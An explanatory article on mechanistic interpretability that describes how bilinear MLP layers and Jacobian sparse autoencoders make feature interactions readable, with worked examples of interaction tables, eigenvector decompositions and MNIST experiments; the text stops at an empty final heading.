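# Architectures and training objectives that make feature interactions readable

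## What is an interaction between features, and why is it hard to read?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by analyzing the computations inside it. These computations involve weights, which are fixed after training, and activations, the intermediate results that the network computes for each input and passes from layer to layer. Researchers have become fairly good at identifying what the activations represent, but they are much worse at explaining how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, lists this among the limitations of the field's most popular method.

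Bilinear layers and Jacobian sparse autoencoders are two designs meant to make feature interactions readable. Bilinear layers change the network so that researchers can read how its features combine directly from its weights. Jacobian sparse autoencoders change the tool researchers use to examine the network, without altering the network.

### Features and superposition

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which each layer updates. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries between the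 two matrices are called hidden units, or neurons. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters (Sharkey, 2023, *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*), so an account of a transformer that omits them leaves out most of the model.

Reading an MLP neuron by neuron mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead worked with features, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in activation space. In a standard example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is approximately the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The definition of a feature is not fully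 settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they conceded that this was slightly circular.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more than d features by letting their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. The smallest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues had five features and two dimensions. When features were nearly always present, training gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features shared the plane as two opposed pairs, and at 90% all five fitted as the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal along its neighbours' directions, which the nonlinearity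 has to filter out. This interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, because they are seldom active at the same time. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out how wide the vector must be in this toy model before every feature gets a direction. With n equally frequent features, r of them active at a time on average, the necessary width grows as r log(n/r), so it depends far more on the number of features active at once than on the total number.

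Superposition means that nobody can read the features off the coordinates. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The entries of the dictionary are its latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the form

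z = TopK(E(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset. The encoder E gives every latent a score, TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder D adds up the directions of the remaining latents. Training pushes the sum x̂ towards x. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly. Earlier SAEs got their sparsity by penalizing the size of the latent activations, which also shrank the activations worth keeping.

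Latents are only candidates for features, and rewriting activations in terms of latents loses some information. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Presence, dependence and interaction

An SAE lists the active latents for each token, but the list doesn't show what the network does with them. To avoid confusing the two, it helps to separate three ideas. Let a be the activation of a feature for negation, b the activation of a feature for negative sentiment, and y the activation of a feature that the MLP produces from them.

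**Presence** is a fact about the input alone. If a = 3, negation is present, and nothing follows about y.

**Dependence** means that the output y changes when one input feature changes. Take y = 2a + 5b. The first derivative ∂y/∂a is 2, so raising a by one raises y by two, whatever the value of b. y depends on both features, but the features don't interact.

Two features **interact** when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Suppose a is a negation feature, b is a sentiment feature, and the output is y = ab. Then ∂y/∂a = b, so negation has no effect when the sentiment feature is off and a large effect when it is strong. The mixed second derivative ∂²y/∂a∂b measures how the effect of a changes as b changes. It is 1 for y = ab and 0 for y = 2a + 5b, where the features don't interact.

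*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses an old definition from statistics, in which two variables a and b interact if the function's mixed second derivative with respect to them is nonzero somewhere on the data. If that derivative is zero everywhere, the function is a sum of two parts, one that doesn't depend on a and one that doesn't depend on b, and a reader can study each part separately. A function can curve in both variables without an interaction between them, as y = a² + b² does.

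For features that are either on or off, differences replace derivatives. The interaction is then y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0), the effect of switching on both minus the effects of switching on each alone. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, to show what is lost without this term. Its interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Integrated Gradients, a standard method for crediting an output to single inputs, gives each input the same credit whether both are off or both are on, although in the second case two real effects have cancelled. The paper also compares two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6%. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not"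 and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad".

### Why the weights of an ordinary MLP give no table

One might hope to compute the interaction of a and b from the weights once and write it down. Suppose that hidden unit h receives the total zₕ = pₕa + qₕb + (contributions from all other active features), applies the nonlinearity σ, and passes the result to y with weight vₕ. Differentiating twice gives

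∂²y/∂a∂b = Σₕ vₕ pₕ qₕ σ″(zₕ)

The numbers vₕ, pₕ and qₕ depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so they are the same for every input. But σ″(zₕ), the curvature of the nonlinearity at zₕ, varies because every active feature contributes to zₕ. GELU, a smooth nonlinearity common in language models, has most of its curvature near zero. A third feature unrelated to negation or sentiment can therefore make the interaction between them grow, shrink or change sign.

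ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, looks simpler and is in one respect worse. Its curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it has none. Janizek and colleagues point out that methods based on plain second derivatives therefore find no interactions whatever in a ReLU network. The interactions are there all the same, hidden in the switching of units on and off. A single unit with three on-off inputs, y = ReLU(a + b + c − 1), is enough to see it:

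| | y, neither a nor b | y, a only | y, b only | y, both | interaction of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The unit acts as an AND gate on a and b when c is off, so they interact, but it adds them when c is on, so they do not. The weights are the same in both cases, so we cannot describe how a and b combine with a single fixed number.

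A real MLP has thousands of such units, and a typical SAE feature spreads over many of them. As Sharkey explains, a ReLU layer multiplies a linear map of its input by a vector of ones and zeros indicating which units are on. Explaining why a given output feature appears requires explaining that vector in terms of the input features, but in general the only way to obtain the vector is to run the layer. Sharkey calls such layers non-decomposable. This makes the layer hard to explain across inputs. On any single token, the on-off vector is known and a researcher can compute whatever derivatives she likes, but she cannot carry the answer over to the next token.

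### Estimating interactions afterwards

Most researchers who study trained networks accept this and estimate the links between features one input at a time. The most direct method is patching, which overwrites one activation with its value from another input, runs the network again and records what changes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", where they measure the model's preference between "is" and "are". Because a separate run for every feature is slow, they used approximations. The simplest, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, which treats the network as linear around the current input. They found its estimates accurate for most SAE features but too low in the first MLP and the early layers. Averaging gradients over ten points between the two activation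 values was markedly more accurate there, and they used this method in their experiments because their models were small enough to make the extra computation practical.

All of this measures dependence, but there are also methods that estimate true pairwise interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, then apply Integrated Gradients to its own output. *SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the network with Gaussian noise so that it has second derivatives to estimate. The compute needed for that estimate grows with the square of the number of inputs, which makes it hard to use on dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents.

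Transcoders separate the part of an interaction that depends on the input from the part fixed by the weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the need for them with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input may show that this feature activates a certain feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would have done the same or whether Polish surnames always do. A transcoder is a much wider ReLU layer trained to imitate the MLP while using few hidden units per token. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another in a later layer is the earlier feature's activation, which varies with the input, multiplied by the overlap between its output direction and the later feature's input direction, which is fixed. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders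 at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. However, the fixed overlap describes the transcoder rather than the MLP, and the transcoder still contains ReLUs.

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradient methods and transcoders share two weaknesses. Both rely on a dataset, so they may fail on inputs unlike it, and both approximate a nonlinear computation that they may not fully capture. The paper doesn't measure either problem. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the local error by switching off one latent at a time in the small model Pythia-70M and predicting, to first order, how the latents one layer later would change. The median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

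Most of that error came from the dictionary. The SAEs kept 16 of 32,768 latents per token, and switching off one latent changed which 16 survived at the next layer in 84% of cases. When Li applied the TopK rule again to the predicted scores, the error fell to 0.121. The network itself was therefore close to linear along these single changes, which supports local methods. But this linearity does not help with interactions, because a function like y = ab is purely an interaction and is still exactly linear in either variable when the other is held fixed.

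### Building the answer in

If the curvature in the mixed derivative formula did not depend on the input, the weights alone would determine one number for each pair of features and each output. Bilinear layers achieve this by multiplying two linear projections of the input entry by entry, with no other nonlinearity. A three-way array, the bilinear tensor, then holds the weight of every pair for every output. However, this requires training or retraining a network with such layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives some reason for caution about training networks to be interpretable, since many earlier attempts to make activations interpretable this way reduced performance, and superposition returned anyway.

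The alternative is to keep the existing network and choose the dictionaries differently. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with a penalty on the first derivatives between their latents, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. The method directly reduces only these dependencies, so any gain in reading interactions has to come from having fewer of them.

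Either approach counts as "readable" only if its account of a layer is exact, small enough to inspect, and correct under intervention. An exact account reproduces the layer's output on every input, including inputs that appear in no dataset, but it can still be too large to read. With 32,000 latents on each side of an MLP, a complete table of pairwise interactions has some 16 trillion entries, one for each combination of two inputs and an output. Even on a single token, with 32 latents active on each side, there are nearly 16,000 such combinations.

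An account is correct under intervention if removing a feature from the actual model abolishes a behaviour whenever the account implies that it will. This needs its own test because the features come from dictionaries that reconstruct the activations imperfectly. For example, in Li's experiment, the corrected predictions were much better at identifying which latents would change, but when Li wrote them back into the model, they were worse than the crude ones at predicting its choice between singular and plural verbs.

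## How does a bilinear layer give an exact table of interactions?

The feed-forward layers in most deployed language models are gated linear units (GLUs), as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). A GLU multiplies its input vector x by two matrices, W and V, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the two together entry by entry (⊙):

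g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

A third matrix P, the down-projection, maps the hidden vector g(x) to the layer's output y. The common variant SwiGLU uses a smooth function called Swish for σ. A bilinear layer has no σ at all:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),  y = P g(x)

This is still nonlinear in x, since doubling x quadruples y. But the only nonlinear step left is a multiplication, and a product of two sums can be expanded term by term.

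### Expanding the product

Take one hidden unit, and let w and v be its rows in W and V. Its activation is

(w·x)(v·x) = (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The last expression sums over all pairs of inputs, weighting the pair (i, j) by wᵢvⱼ. These weights form a square matrix, wvᵀ, so the activation is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. Pearce and colleagues call wvᵀ an interaction matrix. For example, a unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and its interaction matrix has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere.

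Stacking the matrices of all hidden units gives a three-way array, the bilinear tensor. The hidden units are only an intermediate stage, though, and the rest of the network receives y. Output k is a sum of hidden activations with weights Pₖₕ, so its interaction matrix is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices:

yₖ = xᵀ(Σₕ Pₖₕ wₕvₕᵀ)x

Folding P into the tensor leaves one slice for each output coordinate, and the hidden units no longer appear. For any output direction u, summing the slices, each multiplied by the matching entry of u, gives a matrix Q. The layer's output along u is xᵀQx for every input x.

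No such array exists for a layer that keeps its σ. Tarasov and colleagues point out that one can still stack the three weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer into a single block of numbers, but one axis of the block labels the matrices and is not used in the computation.

### Why only the symmetric part counts

Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, the matrix lists every pair twice, and only the sum of the two entries affects the output. Replacing both with their average therefore changes nothing. A short proof splits the matrix into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, for which Aᵀ = −A. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, and only zero equals its own negative. For the unit that computes x₁x₂, averaging gives

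Q = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]]

The pair still has a total weight of 1, now spread over two cells.

Averaging also removes an ambiguity. Many different weights produce the same bilinear layer, since swapping w and v in any hidden unit, doubling w and halving v, or reordering the units changes neither the layer's function nor its symmetric tensor. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result called polarisation to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. According to *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026), applying a nonlinearity to one branch of a GLU rules out swapping the two factors, and for many activation functions it also rules out the rescaling.

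The entries of Q have a direct meaning in terms of the mixed second derivative, the measure of interaction introduced earlier. For y = xᵀQx and two different inputs i and j,

∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 2Qᵢⱼ

This formula contains only weights, unlike the one for an ordinary MLP. For on-off inputs the interaction is also 2Qᵢⱼ, whatever the values of the other inputs, so no third input can remove it as c did in the ReLU example.

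A diagonal entry Qᵢᵢ multiplies xᵢ², so it describes how the output curves as xᵢ alone changes. Pearce and colleagues call this a self-interaction, although it involves no second feature. The output's sensitivity to xᵢ still varies with the full input x, because the first derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is 2ΣⱼQᵢⱼxⱼ. Once x is known, computing this derivative takes only one weighted sum.

### Biases

Every term so far has been a product of two inputs. A layer with only such terms cannot compute y = 2a + 5b, and it gives the same output for x and −x. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that it has to model a linear relation as a quadratic one, but they found that omitting biases did no harm in most of their experiments. The exception was a toy image task that required the network to compare a similarity score with a learned threshold.

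Adding a bias vector to each factor brings back the missing terms:

(Wx + b₁) ⊙ (Vx + b₂) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (b₂ ⊙ Wx + b₁ ⊙ Vx) + b₁ ⊙ b₂

A bias in an ordinary layer adds a constant before the nonlinearity, but the two biases in a bilinear layer together produce the linear term in brackets and the constant term at the end. All the terms fit in one table if we append the constant 1 to the input and give each matrix its own bias as an extra column. The formula in the published paper by Pearce and colleagues mistakenly attaches b₂ to both matrices, when W should get b₁. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the correct formula.

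For the unit (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), which expands to x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2, the correct table is:

| | constant | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Followed literally, the printed formula would give (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 2), which is too large by x₂ + 2.

The row and column of the constant hold the layer's linear effects, and they can outweigh all the other entries. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a classifier with three bilinear layers to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. After they rewrote the network in simpler internal coordinates, entries involving the constant made up about 90% of the norm (the overall size) of the tables in the first two layers, so those layers computed mostly linear effects despite their quadratic form.

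### Sums over pairs

Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023, and his note explains what makes them easier to study by sorting layers according to how input features combine:

- In a *linear* layer, each input feature makes its own contribution to an output feature, regardless of the others.
- In an *additively pairwise nonlinear* layer, the contribution of one feature may depend on the others, but only on one at a time, so the output is a sum over pairs.
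- In a *fully nonlinear* layer, the contribution depends on all active features together and doesn't split into such a sum.

Each output of a bilinear layer without biases is a weighted sum of products of two input features, whereas a standard MLP's output can depend on interactions among many features at once. For 30 features that can each be on or off, specifying a bilinear output takes 465 numbers, one for each pair of different features and one for each feature with itself. Specifying an arbitrary function of those features takes 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion, one for each combination of on and off.

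Sharkey traced the difference between ReLU and bilinear layers to the on-off vector that makes ReLU layers non-decomposable. A bilinear layer replaces this vector with Wx, a linear function of the input, so each input feature's contribution to Wx is known in advance.

Sharkey's larger aim was to extend *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021), which wrote small transformers as sums of separate paths from the input tokens to the output. That work covered only transformers without MLPs, because an MLP with an ordinary nonlinearity can't be split up this way. Sharkey worked out the expansion for a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. The MLP's input is the current token's vector plus the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions. Substituting this sum into both factors of the product gives terms that pair the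 current token with itself, the current token with a head's output, and one head's output with another's. He left deeper transformers to the reader as "lengthy exercises". The expansion also treats the attention weights as given, although an ordinary transformer computes them from the input with a nonlinear function (the softmax).

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried this kind of reading on a one-layer transformer they had trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They left out biases and normalization layers to make the analysis easier. They chose the quotation mark as the output and ranked the interactions between the current token and an earlier token that arrives through an attention head. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speaking such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or a colon. Quotation marks in these stories only mark speech,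 so the rule makes sense. The researchers found it without running the model on any text.

The entries in that case were easy to label because the inputs were tokens. A layer in the middle of a deep network doesn't take tokens as input, so the labels have to come from a dictionary of features.

### From coordinates to features

Because of superposition, a table of interactions between coordinates can be correct and still explain nothing. A quadratic function helps because it stays quadratic under any linear change of coordinates, so the analysis isn't limited to the original ones. According to Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, this is difficult in ordinary MLPs because a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately ties the analysis to the neurons.

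Suppose that a sparse autoencoder on the layer's input writes x as a sum of decoder directions fⱼ, each multiplied by the activation zⱼ of its latent. Putting this sum into xᵀQx gives

xᵀQx = Σⱼₖ (fⱼᵀQfₖ) zⱼzₖ

so the table entry for input latents j and k is fⱼᵀQfₖ. On the output side, Pearce and colleagues take u to be the encoder direction of an output latent, since the thing to explain is how strongly that latent responds. Doing this for every output latent turns the bilinear tensor into a table with two input latents and one output latent for each entry.

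The sum gives the output latent's score before the SAE applies its own nonlinearity. Pearce and colleagues write this nonlinearity as a ReLU, which makes a latent's activation depend only on its own score, but the SAEs in their experiments used TopK with k = 30. Under TopK, a latent with a high score is still set to zero if 30 others score higher. Removing an input feature can therefore switch on an output latent it has no interactions with, by lowering the score of another latent that had kept it out of the top 30. The table has no entry for this effect. In Li's experiment on Pythia-70M, switching off a single latent usually changed which latents survived at the next layer, which suggests that the effect is not rare.

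The input SAE also reconstructs x imperfectly, leaving an error r. This error enters the product, where it adds rᵀQr and a cross term with every active latent. Computing the layer's exact output therefore requires including r as an extra, unlabeled feature. An offset in the input SAE is easier to handle because it acts as a constant input and gets its own row, like a bias.

### A third feature in two dimensions

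A small case shows what the change to features does to the entries. Take the layer y = x₁x₂ with a dictionary of three directions, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The third direction overlaps with both of the others. Its self-interaction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the full table is:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| f₃ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

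If f₁ and f₃ are both active with strength 1, the input is (1.6, 0.8) and the layer outputs 1.28. The table gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.48, which is also 1.28.

All of f₃'s entries come from its overlap with f₁ and f₂, since nothing in the layer was designed for f₃. They are real effects, because an input of f₃ alone produces an output of 0.48. But a reader cannot tell from the table whether training put an interaction there because it is useful, or whether it is interference that the rest of the network tolerates or cancels.

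The table also depends on how the SAE describes an input. The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be f₃ with strength 1, or f₁ with strength 0.6 together with f₂ with strength 0.8. Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly and lead to an output of 0.48, but in the first a single feature acts on its own, and in the second two features interact. The layer's weights give no reason to prefer either description.

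The interaction table depends on the feature dictionary, which is not unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same bilinear layer correctly and publish different tables.

Overlap causes similar trouble in ordinary transformers. Researchers writing in Anthropic's interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, re-express a model's weights as "virtual weights" that connect one dictionary feature directly to another. They argue that even a perfect dictionary would leave interference in these weights, because the features still have to pass through a space with too few dimensions. They found large, confusing connections and identified some of them as interference by estimating how much each weight affects the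 function the model computes. A bilinear table probably needs a comparable filter, because an entry's size doesn't show whether it comes from a real interaction or from interference.

### How large the table is

The language model that Pearce and colleagues studied most closely has six layers, vectors of width 512 and 2,048 hidden units in each MLP. Their SAEs for it had four times as many latents as the vectors have dimensions, which makes 2,048. For one layer, the numbers are:

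| | entries | distinct entries after symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|
| weights W, V and P | 3.1 million | – |
| tensor over coordinates | 134 million | 67 million |
| tensor over SAE latents | 8.6 billion | 4.3 billion |

This is a small model with a narrow dictionary. Tarasov and colleagues estimate that at a width of 4,096, as in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, the tensor over coordinates alone would have about 69 billion entries per layer.

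The tables contain no information beyond the weights and dictionaries that generate them. Three million numbers cannot produce every possible array of 134 million, so a bilinear layer is less expressive than a full bilinear map, in which each entry could take any value, as Dooms and colleagues note. The whole table doesn't have to be stored, because each entry can be computed with one sum over the 2,048 hidden units. Fixing an output latent leaves an ordinary matrix that a computer handles easily.

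The full table is hard for a person to read because of its size. Each layer has 2,048 matrices, one per output latent, and each matrix covers about 2.1 million distinct pairs of input latents. Only 30 input latents are active on a given token, so each output score has just 465 terms there, but a reader who looks only at those terms is explaining the layer one token at a time.

Sharkey foresaw the problem and suggested starting with the largest coefficients and with groups of features that often appear together. Co-occurrence matters because a large entry has no effect on real text if its two features never occur on the same token. But checking for it requires a dataset, and one of the attractions of reading the weights was that it didn't require one. Pearce and colleagues mostly replace each output's matrix with a short list of its eigenvectors, which are directions that do not interact with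 one another.

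## How is the table reduced to patterns a person can read?

An eigenvector of a matrix Q is a direction v that Q stretches without turning, so that Qv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues, which is the main reason why Pearce and colleagues symmetrise each interaction matrix first. If every eigenvector has length 1, the matrix is the sum

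Q = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ

and the layer's output in the chosen direction is

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each term is the input's component along one eigenvector, squared and multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. No term combines two different eigenvectors, so a reader can work out each eigenvector's contribution separately. For any input, the contributions add up to the layer's output.

### A product as two squares

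The interactions are still there, inside the squares. For the unit that computes x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are +0.5 along (1, 1)/√2 and −0.5 along (1, −1)/√2. On inputs that are on or off, the two terms are:

| input | positive eigenvector | negative eigenvector | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An AND gate appears as one positive and one negative eigenvector, whose contributions cancel unless both inputs are on. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly conclude that either input alone produces some output.

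The symmetrised matrix of any product of two linear functions p·x and q·x similarly has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (p·q + |p||q|)/2 and (p·q − |p||q|)/2, which never have the same sign. A matrix with many large eigenvalues has to combine several hidden units.

Because of the square, v and −v give the same result, so only the relative signs of an eigenvector's entries matter. If v is positive on one group of inputs and negative on another, an input that matches just one group produces a large term, and an input that matches both produces a small one. Pearce and colleagues compare this to exclusive-or.

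A full set of eigenvectors is no shorter than the matrix. At a width of 512, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and its 512 eigenvectors have 512 entries each. The method saves reading only if most eigenvalues are close to zero, so that a few eigenvectors approximate the matrix well. Keeping the k eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, along with their eigenvectors, gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. For k = 2, this takes 1,026 numbers.

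"Closest" here means closest in the matrix's entries, not in the outputs on real data. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes little to those outputs if few inputs point along it. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg therefore ranked some of their eigenvectors by average activation on a dataset rather than by eigenvalue. In their image models, the most active eigenvector often ranked first or second by eigenvalue too.

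### What right angles do to overlapping features

Features in superposition overlap, but the eigenvectors for one output cannot. Suppose a layer computes

y = (f₁·x)² + (f₃·x)²

with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), two of the overlapping directions used earlier. The eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45), with eigenvalue 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with eigenvalue 0.4. The larger one lies exactly halfway between f₁ and f₃, and the smaller one measures the difference between them. This description gives the right y for every x, yet neither eigenvector is a feature that the layer detects.

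Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warned that the decomposition may split a feature among several eigenvectors, or produce an eigenvector that makes sense only together with others. The eigenvectors are also not unique when they share an eigenvalue, because any rotation of them is equally valid. When two eigenvalues are merely close, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

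In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues suggest learning a dictionary for the bilinear tensor without requiring its elements to be orthogonal. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* applies a related idea to activations, using an autoencoder in which each latent is a learned quadratic form xᵀWᵢx.

### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on image classifiers. They used MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. The network had a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear head that gives each class a score. The head's weights for a class supply the output direction u, and the embedding weights turn each eigenvector back into an image, so the analysis needs no sparse autoencoder.

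Most of the resulting images are easy to recognise. The top positive eigenvector for a digit either resembles the whole digit or picks out a curve typical of it. For clothes, the top eigenvectors respond to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5, only a few are far from zero. The two largest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5 in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative ones are harder to interpret, but they mostly respond to strokes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve in the top right.

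The negative terms can decide the outcome. For one badly drawn 5, the positive terms for 5, 6 and 8 were about equal, and the network chose correctly because the negative terms reduced the score for 5 least.

A picture of one eigenvector can explain only part of a model's output. In the models of Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The researchers expected the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this activation. As in the AND gate, the eigenvectors don't interact, but a reader has to look at them together to understand the result.

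An eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 has positive and negative regions that correspond to 1s with different slopes, and the square lets it respond to both. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg predict that this will be more common in language models, where features are sparse. They imagine a version of MNIST in which every digit occupies only one quarter of the image, and expect an eigenvector would then contain a pattern for each quarter. Training does not favor separate eigenvectors for patterns that never occur together.

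### Stability and truncation

Separate training runs produce similar pictures, which suggests that the pictures are not accidents of training. Pearce and colleagues trained five models at each of several widths between 30 and 1,000. The top eigenvectors of models of equal width had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity was higher in wider models. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg had earlier compared the eigenvectors of a model of width 300 with their best matches in other models. For roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit, the similarity was about 0.9 in other models of width 300, and still 0.5 to 0.6 in models of width 30.

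Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.04, so these similarities are far above chance. But the true baseline is probably higher, because all digit images have blank margins and smooth strokes.

Truncation tests whether the eigenvectors people look at are also the ones responsible for the model's accuracy. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept ten eigenvectors per digit, counting positive and negative ones, and lost less than 1% accuracy. Pearce and colleagues report a 0.01% drop with a handful per digit. A reader can therefore safely ignore most of the table in these models. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and even a linear model does well on it.

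### Noise and weight decay

How readable the pictures are depends on how the researchers train the network. Without regularisation (measures against overfitting), the eigenvectors have large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, even though those pixels are rarely on. The network had apparently fitted a few outlying images, and the researchers could see this from the weights alone.

Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images removed these patches. Pearce and colleagues tried noise with norms from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at moderate levels and 97.2% at the highest level, which badly distorted the digits. The eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise increased, so the most recognisable pictures did not come from the most accurate model.

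Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference even at high rates. Shifting the training images produced several copies of the same pattern at different positions, and it smoothed the overfitting without removing it.

Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves on how noise affects the number of eigenvectors a reader has to study. In the main text they claim that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but in an appendix they report the opposite. There they divided the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, then squared the ratio, which gives k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while making each picture cleaner. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, reduced the number and had little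 effect on the pictures. The appendix is more convincing because it contains the measurement, and its results imply that noise and weight decay help in different ways.

### When nobody has chosen an output

Eigenvectors require an output direction, and a layer in the middle of a network has no classes to supply one. A higher-order singular value decomposition finds output directions from the tensor itself. It flattens each output's interaction matrix into one long row and stacks the rows, which gives a matrix with one row per output and d² columns for inputs of width d. An ordinary singular value decomposition then writes this as a sum

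B = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ qᵢ

Each term pairs an output direction uᵢ with a flattened matrix qᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ gives the term's importance. Every row of the table is a flattened symmetric matrix, so reshaping qᵢ into a square also gives a symmetric matrix, which has eigenvectors.

On an MNIST model, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a horizontal one, mainly 5. The next separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Several digits share these patterns, so a digit-by-digit analysis would list them repeatedly. But some directions mostly described a single digit, and the less important directions were hard to describe. Pearce and colleagues found the results no easier to interpret than the digit eigenvectors. They expect the method to become more useful, and to require more computation, as the number of outputs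 grows.

### Recovering a hidden rule

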